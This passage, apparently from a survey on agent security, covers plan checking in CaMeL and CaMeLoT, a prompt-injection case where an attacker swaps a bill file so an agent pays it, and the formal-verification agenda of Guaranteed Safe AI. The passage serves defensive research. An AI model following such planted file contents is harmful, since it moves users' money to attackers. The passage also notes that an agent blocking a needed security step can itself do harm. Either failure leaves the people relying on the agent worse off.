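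For an office agent, the usual fallback is to stop, which can also do harm. Suppose an agent has to disconnect a hacked computer, and company policy requires approval first. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL blocks the last step after a long investigation, while the hacker is still connected. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the plan before it runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps and tests rules about their order, including rules that something must eventually happen. If the plan breaks a rule, the language model gets an example of the violation and tries again. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. CaMeLoT can fully express only 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies, because the other six depend at least partly on facts that aren't known until the plan runs.

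The hardest cases are those in which nobody can define the harm. Garby and colleagues' agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. The agent did what the user asked, and a real bill would have carried the same label as the fake one. Refusing to act on any outside file would have stopped both attacks, but in tests with two other models, this reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26. The agent could instead ask the user to approve each payment, but Willison warns that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

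Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious answer in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then supply a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In the small example of the water tank, the limits on the flows are the world model, the rules about the water level and the valve are the specification, and solving the game supplies the proof. For the forged bill, the world model would have to cover who really sent the bill and whether the user owed the money.

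Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the idea. The proposal is still mainly a research agenda. The language-model agents described here rely on rules about tools, data and the order of steps, and Koomullil explicitly declines to describe the world formally.
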